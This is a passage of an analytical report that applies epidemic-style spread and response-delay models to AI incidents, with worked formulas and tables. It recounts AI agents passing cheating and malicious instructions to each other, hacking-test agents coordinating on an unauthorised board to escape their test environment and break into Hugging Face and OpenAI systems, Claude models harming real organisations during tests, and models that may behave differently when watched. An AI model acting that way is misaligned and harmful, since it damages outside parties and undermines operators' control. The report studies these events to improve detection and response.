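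That growth is an extrapolation, because the researchers kept the number of meetings fixed at each step. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Counting new cases directly can mislead if the network is small. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim with one of six Grok 4.3 agents. On average, 0.67 contacts accepted the claim when that agent had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five. This was a third of the contacts each time, so the increase came entirely from the additional contacts.

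The experiment's design largely fixed that one-third rate in advance. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its own information and its neighbours' reports were, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. Agents with more reliable information of their own never accepted the planted claim. So even where the claim directly caused 1.67 new cases, it reached only a third of the other agents and then stopped.

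Niu and colleagues also simulated networks of 32 agents, using transmission rates they chose themselves. Outbreaks reached seven or more agents in only 20% of runs at an *R* of 1.2, and in 58% at 2.4. Even at 0.64, about 5% of runs reached seven agents by chance.

### A few agents cause most of the cases

The most detailed measurements come from simulated workplaces of 30 people, each with an AI assistant. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a script controlled when the assistants read and wrote files, while real models determined what they wrote and remembered. Malicious instructions started in three files and could spread between assistants only through shared files.

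Assistants infected during the first 15 steps of the schedule infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Later in the runs, *R* fell below 1 as few uninfected assistants remained. The estimates are based on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. One assistant infected 19 others, and without it the highest estimate would fall from 2.1 to about 1.4.

The number of infected assistants rose by about one every two steps, so going from five to ten took about ten steps and going from ten to 20 took about 20. The usual rule gives a constant doubling time of about 14 steps, based on the average early *R* of 1.66 and the median generation interval of ten steps. That interval was mainly due to how often the script gave each assistant a turn. Assistants usually adopted the instructions once they read an infected file, but they didn't come across such files very often.

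In these workplaces, each extra step of waiting therefore added about the same number of cases, as with a faulty release that has a constant number of users. A reproduction number above 1 does not by itself justify using the response-window formula.

Spread was also very uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Each of the top three spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. An operator with little time could start by checking the most widely read files, which would probably prevent more cases than checking assistants in the order they were infected.

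Some files remained dangerous for a long time. One infected 14 assistants directly over 41 steps. In another run, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps, more than twice the median generation interval, then resumed because its files were still in circulation. A long quiet period therefore doesn't prove that an incident is over.

### From rounds to hours

The researchers measured spread in several different units, none of which has a fixed length in real time:

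| Study | Result | Basis | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds | Measured | Round of work |
| Hu and colleagues | *R* above 1 for one model on hard problems | Calculated from measured rates | Handover |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 55% chance of passing a message on | Measured | Meeting |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Early *R* of 1.3 to 2.1, generation interval of ten steps | Measured with real models in a scripted workplace | Scheduled step |
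| Niu and colleagues, Grok experiment | 0.67 to 1.67 new cases from the first | Measured, but largely fixed by the instructions | Generation |
| Niu and colleagues, simulation | Outbreaks in 5% to 58% of runs | Simulated with chosen rates | Arbitrary |

In Vaid's network experiment, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, which means it doubled about every 2.1 rounds. How fast that is in clock time depends on the length of a round. Cheating doubles in about 21 minutes if agents read their neighbours' work every ten minutes, and in about two days if they read it once a day.

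Suppose 1% of agents are cheating and an operator wants to keep the share below 10%. By the response-window formula, the operator has about 70 minutes if the agents read each other's work every ten minutes, and about a week if they read it daily. The same experimental result could therefore mean that the operator needs an automatic response in the first case but has time to discuss what to do in the second.

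Both figures are rough. Vaid did not observe growth from 1%, and some of the measured rise came from agents that began cheating without copying anyone. Growth from a low level could also be faster than the measured average, because many agents already had cheating neighbours by the time the share reached 30%.

The contact rate can also determine whether an outbreak happens at all. In a hypothetical case, operators isolate a misbehaving agent after two hours on average, and a third of the agents that read its work copy its behaviour. If one agent reads the work each day, *R* is about 0.03 and the behaviour dies out. If one reads it every ten minutes, an average of 12 agents read it before the isolation, and *R* is 4. Cases would then double about every 28 minutes if agents are isolated at a constant rate, as the compartment models assume. A company that speeds up its agents without speeding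 up its response could therefore cause a fault to spread that would otherwise have died out.

To estimate how long it has to respond, an operator needs to know how often its agents read each other's work, how likely they are to copy a naturally occurring failure, and how long a misbehaving agent stays active. The likelihood of copying is the hardest to measure because it varies so much between models and tasks. It is easier to measure how often agents read each other's work, since the operator can count reads of shared files and messages in its logs before anything goes wrong, and recount whenever it adds agents or gives them a new communication channel.

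## How quickly recorded AI incidents grew and were stopped

The experiments in the previous section measured spread in rounds, meetings and handovers, but reports on real incidents give clock times. Reports on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face are unusually detailed. OpenAI's agents went from the first leaked file to administrator access in 18 hours. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about similar behaviour two weeks earlier, but staff decided not to stop the agents. Most of the delay came from failing to see how serious the warnings were.

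The incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and the agents' recorded reasoning.

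### How fast agents joined in

One agent posted the first message on the main board at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Three hours later 53 agents had posted, which implies a doubling time of about 31 minutes. After six hours the count was 76, compared with the roughly 2,800 it would have reached at that pace.

Early growth probably slowed because few of the agents running at the time had a reason to look for help. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many more agents joined when researchers launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and the total reached about 1,200 by the end of 13 July. So part of the growth came from OpenAI's decisions to start new runs, and holding those runs back would have been an easy way to limit it.

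The attack spread quickly among agents already on the board. About 20% were taking part early on 11 July, when one agent got a Hugging Face server to return private files, and over 90% were taking part by that afternoon. This is only about two doublings, too few to show whether the growth was exponential. The attack also didn't have to pass from one agent to the next, because hundreds of agents could read the same announcement. Isolating the agents one at a time would have done little to slow the spread while that announcement stayed up.

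Wu and colleagues caution that agents can converge on one board without recruiting each other, because they may have had the same instructions or found the board independently. There is some evidence of independent discovery. Other agents were using a different board about five hours before the main one started, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier one. But Wijk and colleagues also found agents whose reasoning shows that they joined the attack after reading messages about it. Probably some agents were recruited and others came without being recruited, and nobody has estimated a reproduction number that separates the two.

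### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The first internal data left Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The times below come from OpenAI's report and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's account by the IT company noze.

| Time since the first leak | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | A production server returned internal files, including credentials |
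| 26 minutes | An agent posted the credentials on the message board |
| 11.5 hours | Agents ran their first command on a production server |
| 15 hours | Agents had full control of one server and were spreading to 11 |
| 18 hours | Agents had administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 44 hours | Agents were downloading private source code |
| 58 hours | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut off network access |

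The agents' access grew in jumps. The largest came at 18 hours, when they used one stolen credential to get into several groups of servers at once, much as the npm worms reached dozens of packages through one stolen account. Agents gained most of their access in the first third of the intrusion. The first day of the delay did the most damage, whereas the last day does the most when harm grows exponentially. A response within ten hours would have come before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Shortening the delay from 58 hours to 48 would have prevented much less harm, because the agents already had the source code by then.

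The final damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

The agents' activity didn't grow steadily either. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, including the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment and their preparations for the attack. There were 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Someone extrapolating from the first two days would have concluded that the danger was passing, but the third day was the busiest. The counts measure effort rather than harm, since most of the agents' attempts failed.

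Hugging Face's security system detected the attack while it was under way. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that AI tools connected several weak signals and identified a wider attack, but the system didn't mark the alert as critical, so nobody paged the on-call team immediately. The company said it lost valuable response time as a result. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Staff therefore probably learned of the attack on the Monday they stopped it, after the agents had operated unhindered over the weekend.

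The attack had already weakened by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day, more than 30 hours before the last recorded action. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Cutting off access ended the remaining activity at Hugging Face, but it can't explain a decline that had already begun. Wood makes a similar argument about England's lockdown.

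### Warnings that didn't lead to a response

OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The length of its response delay depends on which event counts as the start:

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|
| First message on a shared board, 12 May | 68 days |
| A team at OpenAI sees board activity and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 54 days |
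| Security alert about agents in the same test, 27 June | 22 days |
| First message on the main July board, 8 July | 10.8 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 8.5 days |
| The alert that led to the shutdown, 19 July | 5.6 hours |

The activity in May came from other agents in other runs, so 68 days isn't the length of one continuous outbreak. But the warnings were about the same kind of behaviour, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

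The clearest example is the alert of 27 June, which was triggered when a tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Detection had worked, so a faster detector would have made no difference. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

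Responders working at human speed could have protected Hugging Face. Almost 54 hours passed between the first message on the main July board and the first leak. OpenAI could have taken a day to notice the new board and another day to decide, and still have stopped the runs in time. After the first leak, agents took only 18 hours to gain administrator access.

### A shutdown that gained two days

OpenAI intervened once before the intrusion. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software store, which delivers program packages to agents without their own internet connection. Eight days later, late on 4 July, their heavy traffic crashed the store. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and took the store offline the same day. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

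The rebuild erased the agents' messages and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator access. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they began building a new message board.

The rebound resembles those in epidemics when governments lifted their measures while most people were still susceptible. OpenAI had removed one vulnerability and the old messages, but the restarted agents still had unsolvable tasks, a shared store and a tendency to work around their limits. Some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board was in use, so deleting the messages couldn't remove what the model had learned. Responders shut the tests down quickly once they understood part of the problem, but keeping the tests off until they understood the rest would probably have prevented the attack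 on Hugging Face.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs was about something else. On 19 July, agents broke into the company's own research systems. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. The agents used that time as follows:

| Time after the alert | What the agents did |
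|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Stole access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Took full control of a server |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | Created an administrator account |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | Solved the hacking task that OpenAI had set them |

Harm again grew in jumps, and each successful step made the next one easier. The agents read the 956 secrets almost three hours after the alert. A response within two hours of the alert would have come before all four steps in the table, although the agents had clearly done something earlier to set it off.

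Part of this incident grew out of the previous one. Agents from a different model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had stolen the store's signing key on 13 July, about six days before. As in the simulated workplaces of the previous section, old files restarted the problem after a pause.

The response took much longer to finish than to begin. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They deleted the administrator account listed in the table eight hours after an agent created it. On 23 July, responders reported that all work by that family of models had been shut down, but six days later they found another copy still in use. OpenAI could date its response to 19, 20, 23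 or 29 July, depending on whether it counts the first stopped run, the last, or a step in between.

### Incidents that grew differently

OpenAI contained another problem while the model involved was still in limited internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, trained to work on tasks for long periods, that failed in ways the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Few people could use the model, which limited the harm even before anyone responded. OpenAI's summary doesn't include a detection time or a count of failures, so we can't tell from this case how much a day's delay would have mattered.

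Some incidents are contained without any response. On 13 July, the agents at Hugging Face proposed a change to its source code, apparently so that an automated system would run it and reveal more credentials. Existing controls blocked the attempt. Earlier, at OpenAI, agents had replaced a trusted software image in the store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no sign that another job had used the replacement, but nothing in particular had prevented this, and the replacement might have spread widely if another job had requested that image.

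Two incidents from the first section fill in the other patterns: harm from Grok's images built up hour by hour, while the deletion at PocketOS was a single jump. The table compares the cases with usable times:

| Incident | Start | Detection | First response | Lasting effect | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | No, agents were back online on 8 July | Sustained activity |
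| Hugging Face | 11 July | Automatic alert, not marked critical | 13 July | Yes, the last recorded action was the same day | Jumps |
| OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | Yes, after further clean-up | Jumps |
| PocketOS | Day of the deletion | After the deletion | Recovery only | Not applicable | Single jump |

None of these incidents grew exponentially for more than a few hours, so the response-window formula would have been a poor guide. In the three with several jumps or sustained activity, an early measure could still have prevented a lot. Its value depended on which credential or system the agents were about to reach, which a doubling time doesn't measure.

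### Pauses, alerts and a halt within 35 seconds

Both companies have since tried to shorten their delays. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that severe ones page a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This addresses the failure of 11 July, provided the system classifies the next attack as severe.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which models learn by trial and error) for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The company said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be capable enough at hacking to count as a critical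 risk. OpenAI was therefore acting partly on what Astra might be able to do, before it had caused an incident. The largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold after the two weeks.

In a second pause, this time after an actual lapse, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this pause and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

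The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, after detection and decision. For detection, SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. The decision has no published time limit. On 19 July, investigating the alert and deciding what to do took most of 5 hours and 34 minutes.

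These intervals matter because AI systems can do a lot in a short time. On 11 July, the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak.

| Interval | Agent actions at the 11 July rate | Images at Grok's peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, halt order to stop | 3 | 65 |
| 30 minutes, goal for an alert | 160 | 3,350 |
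| 5 hours 34 minutes, alert to first stops on 19 July | 1,780 | 37,300 |

If OpenAI met both targets but took as long to decide as it did on 19 July, the total delay would be about six hours. The 35-second halt would be less than 0.2% of that, so making it faster would save almost no time. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises rules on which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may stop a run. Those rules could save far more time, especially if they would have forced a different answer on 27 June.

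Stopping a model's output also leaves in place anything the model has already set up. At Hugging Face, agents installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds, and created workloads that came back after staff deleted individual copies. Stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them. Halting the agents within 35 seconds would keep them from making new decisions, but responders would still need to find and remove the scripts and workloads and cancel any stolen credentials.

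### What incident reports leave out

People can only report incidents that somebody noticed. Responders discovered how badly agents had compromised the software store after the agents crashed it. If the agents had sent less traffic, the tests might have continued longer. OpenAI dates the first file agents left in the store to 20 April, well before the May messages, and reconstructed much of this early history afterwards. Wu and colleagues mention another reconstruction, which used a public wiki's saved revisions to find about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. Such activity could leave little trace on a site that keeps no old versions.

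Incidents missing from the record could bias these results in either direction. Incidents that die out by themselves rarely lead to a long investigation, so the published cases probably overstate how often a problem grows. Quiet incidents that nobody has found would have longer delays than any in the tables above. Measures that work within minutes are also easy to miss because they leave little harm to investigate.

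The independent evidence covers only part of the July incident. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own response. The account of events from 19 July onwards therefore comes from the company that made the decisions. Within the investigated period, Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of most actions and relied on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people. The hour-by-hour figures for the message board may be slightly off, but an error of an hour would barely change a delay of several days.

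No report can show what would have happened with a faster response. Epidemiologists could rerun a model of England's first wave with earlier measures, but nobody has a comparable model of the Hugging Face agents, which looked for another route whenever one closed. It is reasonable to infer that cutting them off after ten hours would have spared the company most of the intrusion, but they might have found another way in. The shutdown of 5 July is the closest available evidence, and agents were online again within three days. It is impossible to tell from this whether stopping the tests on 27 June would have ended the problem or only caused the same rebound a week earlier.

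## Harm that can be undone, stays in one place or is easy to see

The recorded incidents in the previous section mostly grew in jumps, and some AI harms don't grow from case to case at all. Six more hours of delay can therefore multiply the harm by eight or add nothing to it. How much a delay matters also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, how far it can reach and how soon somebody notices it. AI incidents vary much more in these respects than epidemics, in which nobody can undo a death and people infect others before they feel ill.

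### Six more hours of delay

The table shows how many people four imaginary incidents harm in total if a response stops all further harm at hour 6, 12 or 18:

| Incident | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 10 people at the start, doubling every two hours | 80 | 640 | 5,120 |
| Linear: 10 people an hour | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Logistic: same start and growth rate as the exponential incident, but only 100 people within reach | 47 | 88 | 98 |
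| Single event: 100 people at hour 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Saturation slows the logistic incident. Its total after *t* hours is 100/(1 + 9 × 2^(−*t*/2)).

Waiting from hour 6 to hour 12 harms 560 more people in the exponential incident, 60 in the linear one and about 41 in the logistic one. Delay in the logistic incident does the most harm around hour 6, when each extra hour harms about nine more people. By hour 12 that incident has harmed most of the people it can reach, and waiting another six hours harms only 11 more.

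An operator can't tell linear from exponential harm early on just by counting the people harmed. An incident that harms 10 people an hour and one whose total doubles every two hours can both reach 20 people by hour 2 and 40 by hour 4, and at hour 6 the totals are still close, at 60 and 80. Finding out whether each case causes further cases helps more. If misbehaving agents are passing instructions to each other, the operator should prepare for 640 people harmed by hour 12 rather than 120.

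The single event does the same harm in every column because it is over before anyone responds. But usually nobody knows in advance when such an event will happen. Suppose an agent has a stolen password and, in each hour until it acts, a 10% chance of using the password to harm 100 people. The expected harm is 47 people if the operator cancels the password after six hours and 72 if it takes 12. The first hour of delay adds ten people to the expected harm and the twelfth adds three, whereas exponential harm grows by more each hour.

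### When the operator can undo the harm

If an operator can cheaply undo 90% of the harm, for instance by refunding wrong charges, the exponential incident leaves 8 people with lasting harm at hour 6 and 64 at hour 12. Waiting from hour 6 to hour 12 still multiplies the loss by eight, but the loss is a tenth as large. An operator that would accept 80 lasting cases now has until about hour 12.6 instead of hour 6, a gain of log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doubling times. Undoing half of the harm would gain one doubling time, and undoing 99% would gain about 6.6.

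Repairing harm gives responders more extra time when the harm grows linearly than when it grows exponentially. If an incident harms 10 people an hour and the limit is 60 lasting cases, responders have six hours when no cases can be repaired and 60 hours when 90% can.

Repair takes staff, and exponential harm can grow faster than they can repair it. Suppose the operator can refund only 200 people before it is too late for the others. At hour 6, it can still help all 72 eligible people, which leaves 8 with lasting harm. At hour 12, 576 people are eligible and 376 of them get nothing. Together with the 64 who are not eligible, that leaves 440 people with lasting harm. With this limit on refunds, the six-hour delay multiplies the number of people with lasting harm by 55. In the epidemic model of Müller and colleagues, care gets worse in a similar way as hospitals fill up. Repair can also have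 a deadline. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent transfer in the first hours but not after the thief has withdrawn the money.

Some harm can't be undone. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked medical record secret again. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and run the model without the developer's controls. The operator has to act before a death, a leak of medical records or a theft of weights happens, because it can't make up for a slow response by repairing the harm later.

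In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, which may not be possible if an AI accident is irreversible or global. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in such industries. The median score was 18%, and measures against loss of control over AI systems were among the least developed. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development, which leaves the decision to be made during the incident. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could be better or worse prepared than its score suggests.

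Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models that the company's own staff use, and concludes that the company's measures would probably mitigate both. The separation makes sense because monitors that read an agent's records after it acts can limit reversible harm, but irreversible harm calls for measures that block an action before it happens, such as a sandbox, a test environment closed off from other systems.

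### Recovery depends on who can act

Companies and regulators can sometimes stop a kind of harm from recurring even when they can't undo it. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its self-driving operations, and regulators in several states investigated. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving cars returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months, as they had after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. They attribute this to the small number of companies, which ran identifiable fleets under government permits.

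No such recovery followed the spread of deepfakes. Users had copied deepfake software thousands of times on GitHub before any authority tried to control it, and no regulator can recall software from anonymous people around the world. This probably helps explain why the risk stayed high for at least 43 months.

Measures against deepfakes may still work if they apply at a point many users must pass through. Abraham and colleagues estimate that a TikTok policy of August 2020 lowered the risk by 1.78 standard deviations. Later measures that didn't apply at such a point, including the EU's AI Act, either had no measurable effect or preceded a rise in risk. The TikTok estimate is based on little data, because the database contains very few deepfake incidents from before 2023.

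### Limits on how far harm can reach

The logistic incident can harm at most 100 people, however long the response is delayed, because it cannot reach anyone else. Operators can set such a limit in advance by restricting access to a model or isolating groups of agents from each other. They can also release an update in stages, starting with a small share of users.

If a company with a million users releases a faulty update that harms one in 1,000 of the users who receive it every hour, a full release harms 1,000 people an hour, or 6,000 by hour 6. Releasing it to 1% of users first would reduce the harm to 10 people an hour, or 60 by hour 6. To keep the total to 60 after a full release, the company would have to respond within 3.6 minutes.

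When a company releases an update in stages, the first stage has to last longer than the response delay. A company that extends the update to everyone after one day, but needs three days to notice a fault, loses most of the benefit. A small first group also makes rare harm harder to see. If a fault harms only one user in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it harms no one in a group of 10,000.

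A full release has no close counterpart in an epidemic. In the simulation by Müller and colleagues, 8,000 infectious people would take about seven weeks to become a million, which gives a government some time to notice. A model update can reach a million users on the day of its release. The harm then grows only linearly, but the operator still can't assume it has time to spare, because at 1,000 people an hour the harm exceeds that from the exponential incident for the first 22 hours.

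A company that can send an update to every user at once can usually withdraw it the same way. It loses that ability when people download a model and run it themselves, as they do with deepfake software.

Isolation also limits harm only while it holds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The tests' instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and tests with a common builder can share a weakness that nobody notices.

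In a different set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. If the tests had been isolated from the internet, the same behaviour would probably have stayed inside the simulated network.

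The models in both sets of tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so preventing outside harm depended heavily on isolation. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation would limit the damage from such behaviour but wouldn't correct it.

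### Harm that nobody has noticed

If nobody notices the exponential incident until it has harmed 80 people, the number has already doubled three times. With a limit of 640 people, the operator then has six hours left to decide and act, instead of the 12 it had at the start. A monitor that raised an alarm at 20 people would leave ten hours.

AI incidents can be easier to see than infections because computers keep logs. Epidemiologists had to estimate when people in England caught COVID-19, whereas an AI company can often read what an agent did and when. But someone has to check the right logs. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed a set of records from other tests that had internet access, and those records contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August, about seven months later.

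Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but the first pass would have missed any incident without those signs, and Anthropic relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

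Monitoring can also leave out some agents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. If misbehaviour arose at random, this gap would matter little, because even at 75% the chance that the first three cases all fall in the gap is under 2%. The gap matters much more if misbehaviour starts in a group of agents that all run without monitoring, because the number of cases could double several times before the misbehaviour reaches a monitored agent.

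A model might also hide its behaviour by acting differently when it recognises a test, which a virus cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and are better at acting covertly. If so, good test results could lead a company to monitor a model less closely in use, which would delay detection.

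Other harm is hard to see because it affects many people slightly. If a chatbot's poor financial advice costs a million people €5 each, the total loss is €5 million, but few of them will notice or complain. The company's logs contain all of those conversations, but no single conversation looks like an incident. To find this kind of harm, the company has to compare results across many users.

### How well incident databases track harm

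Regulators and researchers usually can't read a company's logs, so they depend on public reports. Abraham and colleagues tested how well such reports track events for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report collisions within ten days. They assigned each month to one of six phases, such as rapid expansion, once using the public reports in the AI Incident Database and once using the mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months compared, against 9.7% expected by chance. In their conference abstract, the researchers describe this agreement as near chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

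Late reports don't explain most of the mismatch. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. The database's reliance on the news is a bigger problem. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. It also missed three of the five points at which the mandatory reports showed a lasting change. But many of the collisions may have been too minor for journalists to cover, so the database could still be better at tracking serious harm.

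The mismatch also weakens the evidence that self-driving cars recovered from the Tesla and Uber crashes. That evidence, a return to normal within 6 to 12 months, comes from the same news-based record, so it may partly reflect journalists losing interest.

Incident counts also don't account for changes in use. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more miles. The rate per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline wasn't statistically significant.

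Abraham and colleagues learned more from reading the incident descriptions than from counting the incidents. They could tell from the descriptions when Cruise began operating in California and when it left the market. Both events changed how much risk the public faced. Because they read the descriptions themselves, this is weaker evidence than a test with an outside panel would be.

Databases record some kinds of harm later than others. The mean lag for self-driving incidents is 170 days, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 is one day. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot. Still, a harm that doubles every month would grow about fiftyfold in 170 days and hardly at all in one day.

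*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that today's public data, though imperfect, can support meaningful analysis. Its method is to take a narrow question, such as whether chatbots are contributing to self-harm, and estimate the trends in harm and in use separately. Such analysis could help a regulator decide where to demand better safeguards, but it would come too late for an operator who has to respond within hours.

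### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can see evidence that never reaches a public database. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

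These doubts matter even if the current risk is low. If models become more capable and monitoring doesn't improve with them, the same delay in detection could allow more harm.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and they say their conclusions didn't change during its review.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

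## When to act on weak evidence

Better monitoring alerts an operator earlier, but usually on less evidence. OpenAI's responders had a real warning on 27 June 2026 and let the run continue. If they had stopped every run that set off an alert, they would probably have stopped many harmless ones too. Whether to act at once or check first depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, how much harm a needless response would do, and how quickly a real incident would get worse during the check.

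### A rule for acting now or waiting

An operator who receives an alarm can respond now or spend a time *D* checking. If the check exposes a false alarm, the operator does nothing further. Otherwise the response starts when the check ends. The choice depends on five more quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the alarm is real
- *L*, the loss if the operator stops the harm now
- *F*, the cost of a needless response
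- *q*, the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm
- *T*, the doubling time of the harm

Acting now has an expected cost of *pL* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting lets the loss from a real incident grow to *L* × 2^(*D*/*T*), but avoids a needless response with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *pL* × 2^(*D*/*T*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*F*. Acting now is therefore better if

*p* × *L* × (2^(*D*/*T*) − 1) > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *F*.

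The left side is the expected extra harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding needless responses. The cost of responding to a real incident appears on neither side because the operator incurs it whether or not it waits.

For example, suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real. A real incident would cause a €2 million loss even if the operator acted now, and a needless response would cost €1 million. Six hours of checking has a 50% chance of exposing a false alarm, so waiting saves an expected €400,000 in needless responses (80% × 50% × €1 million). If harm doubles every six hours, waiting also adds an expected €400,000 in losses (20% × €2 million), which cancels the saving.

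| Doubling time | Extra harm to expect from waiting | Better choice | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | €76,000 | Wait | 57% |
| 12 hours | €166,000 | Wait | 38% |
| 6 hours | €400,000 | Equal | 20% |
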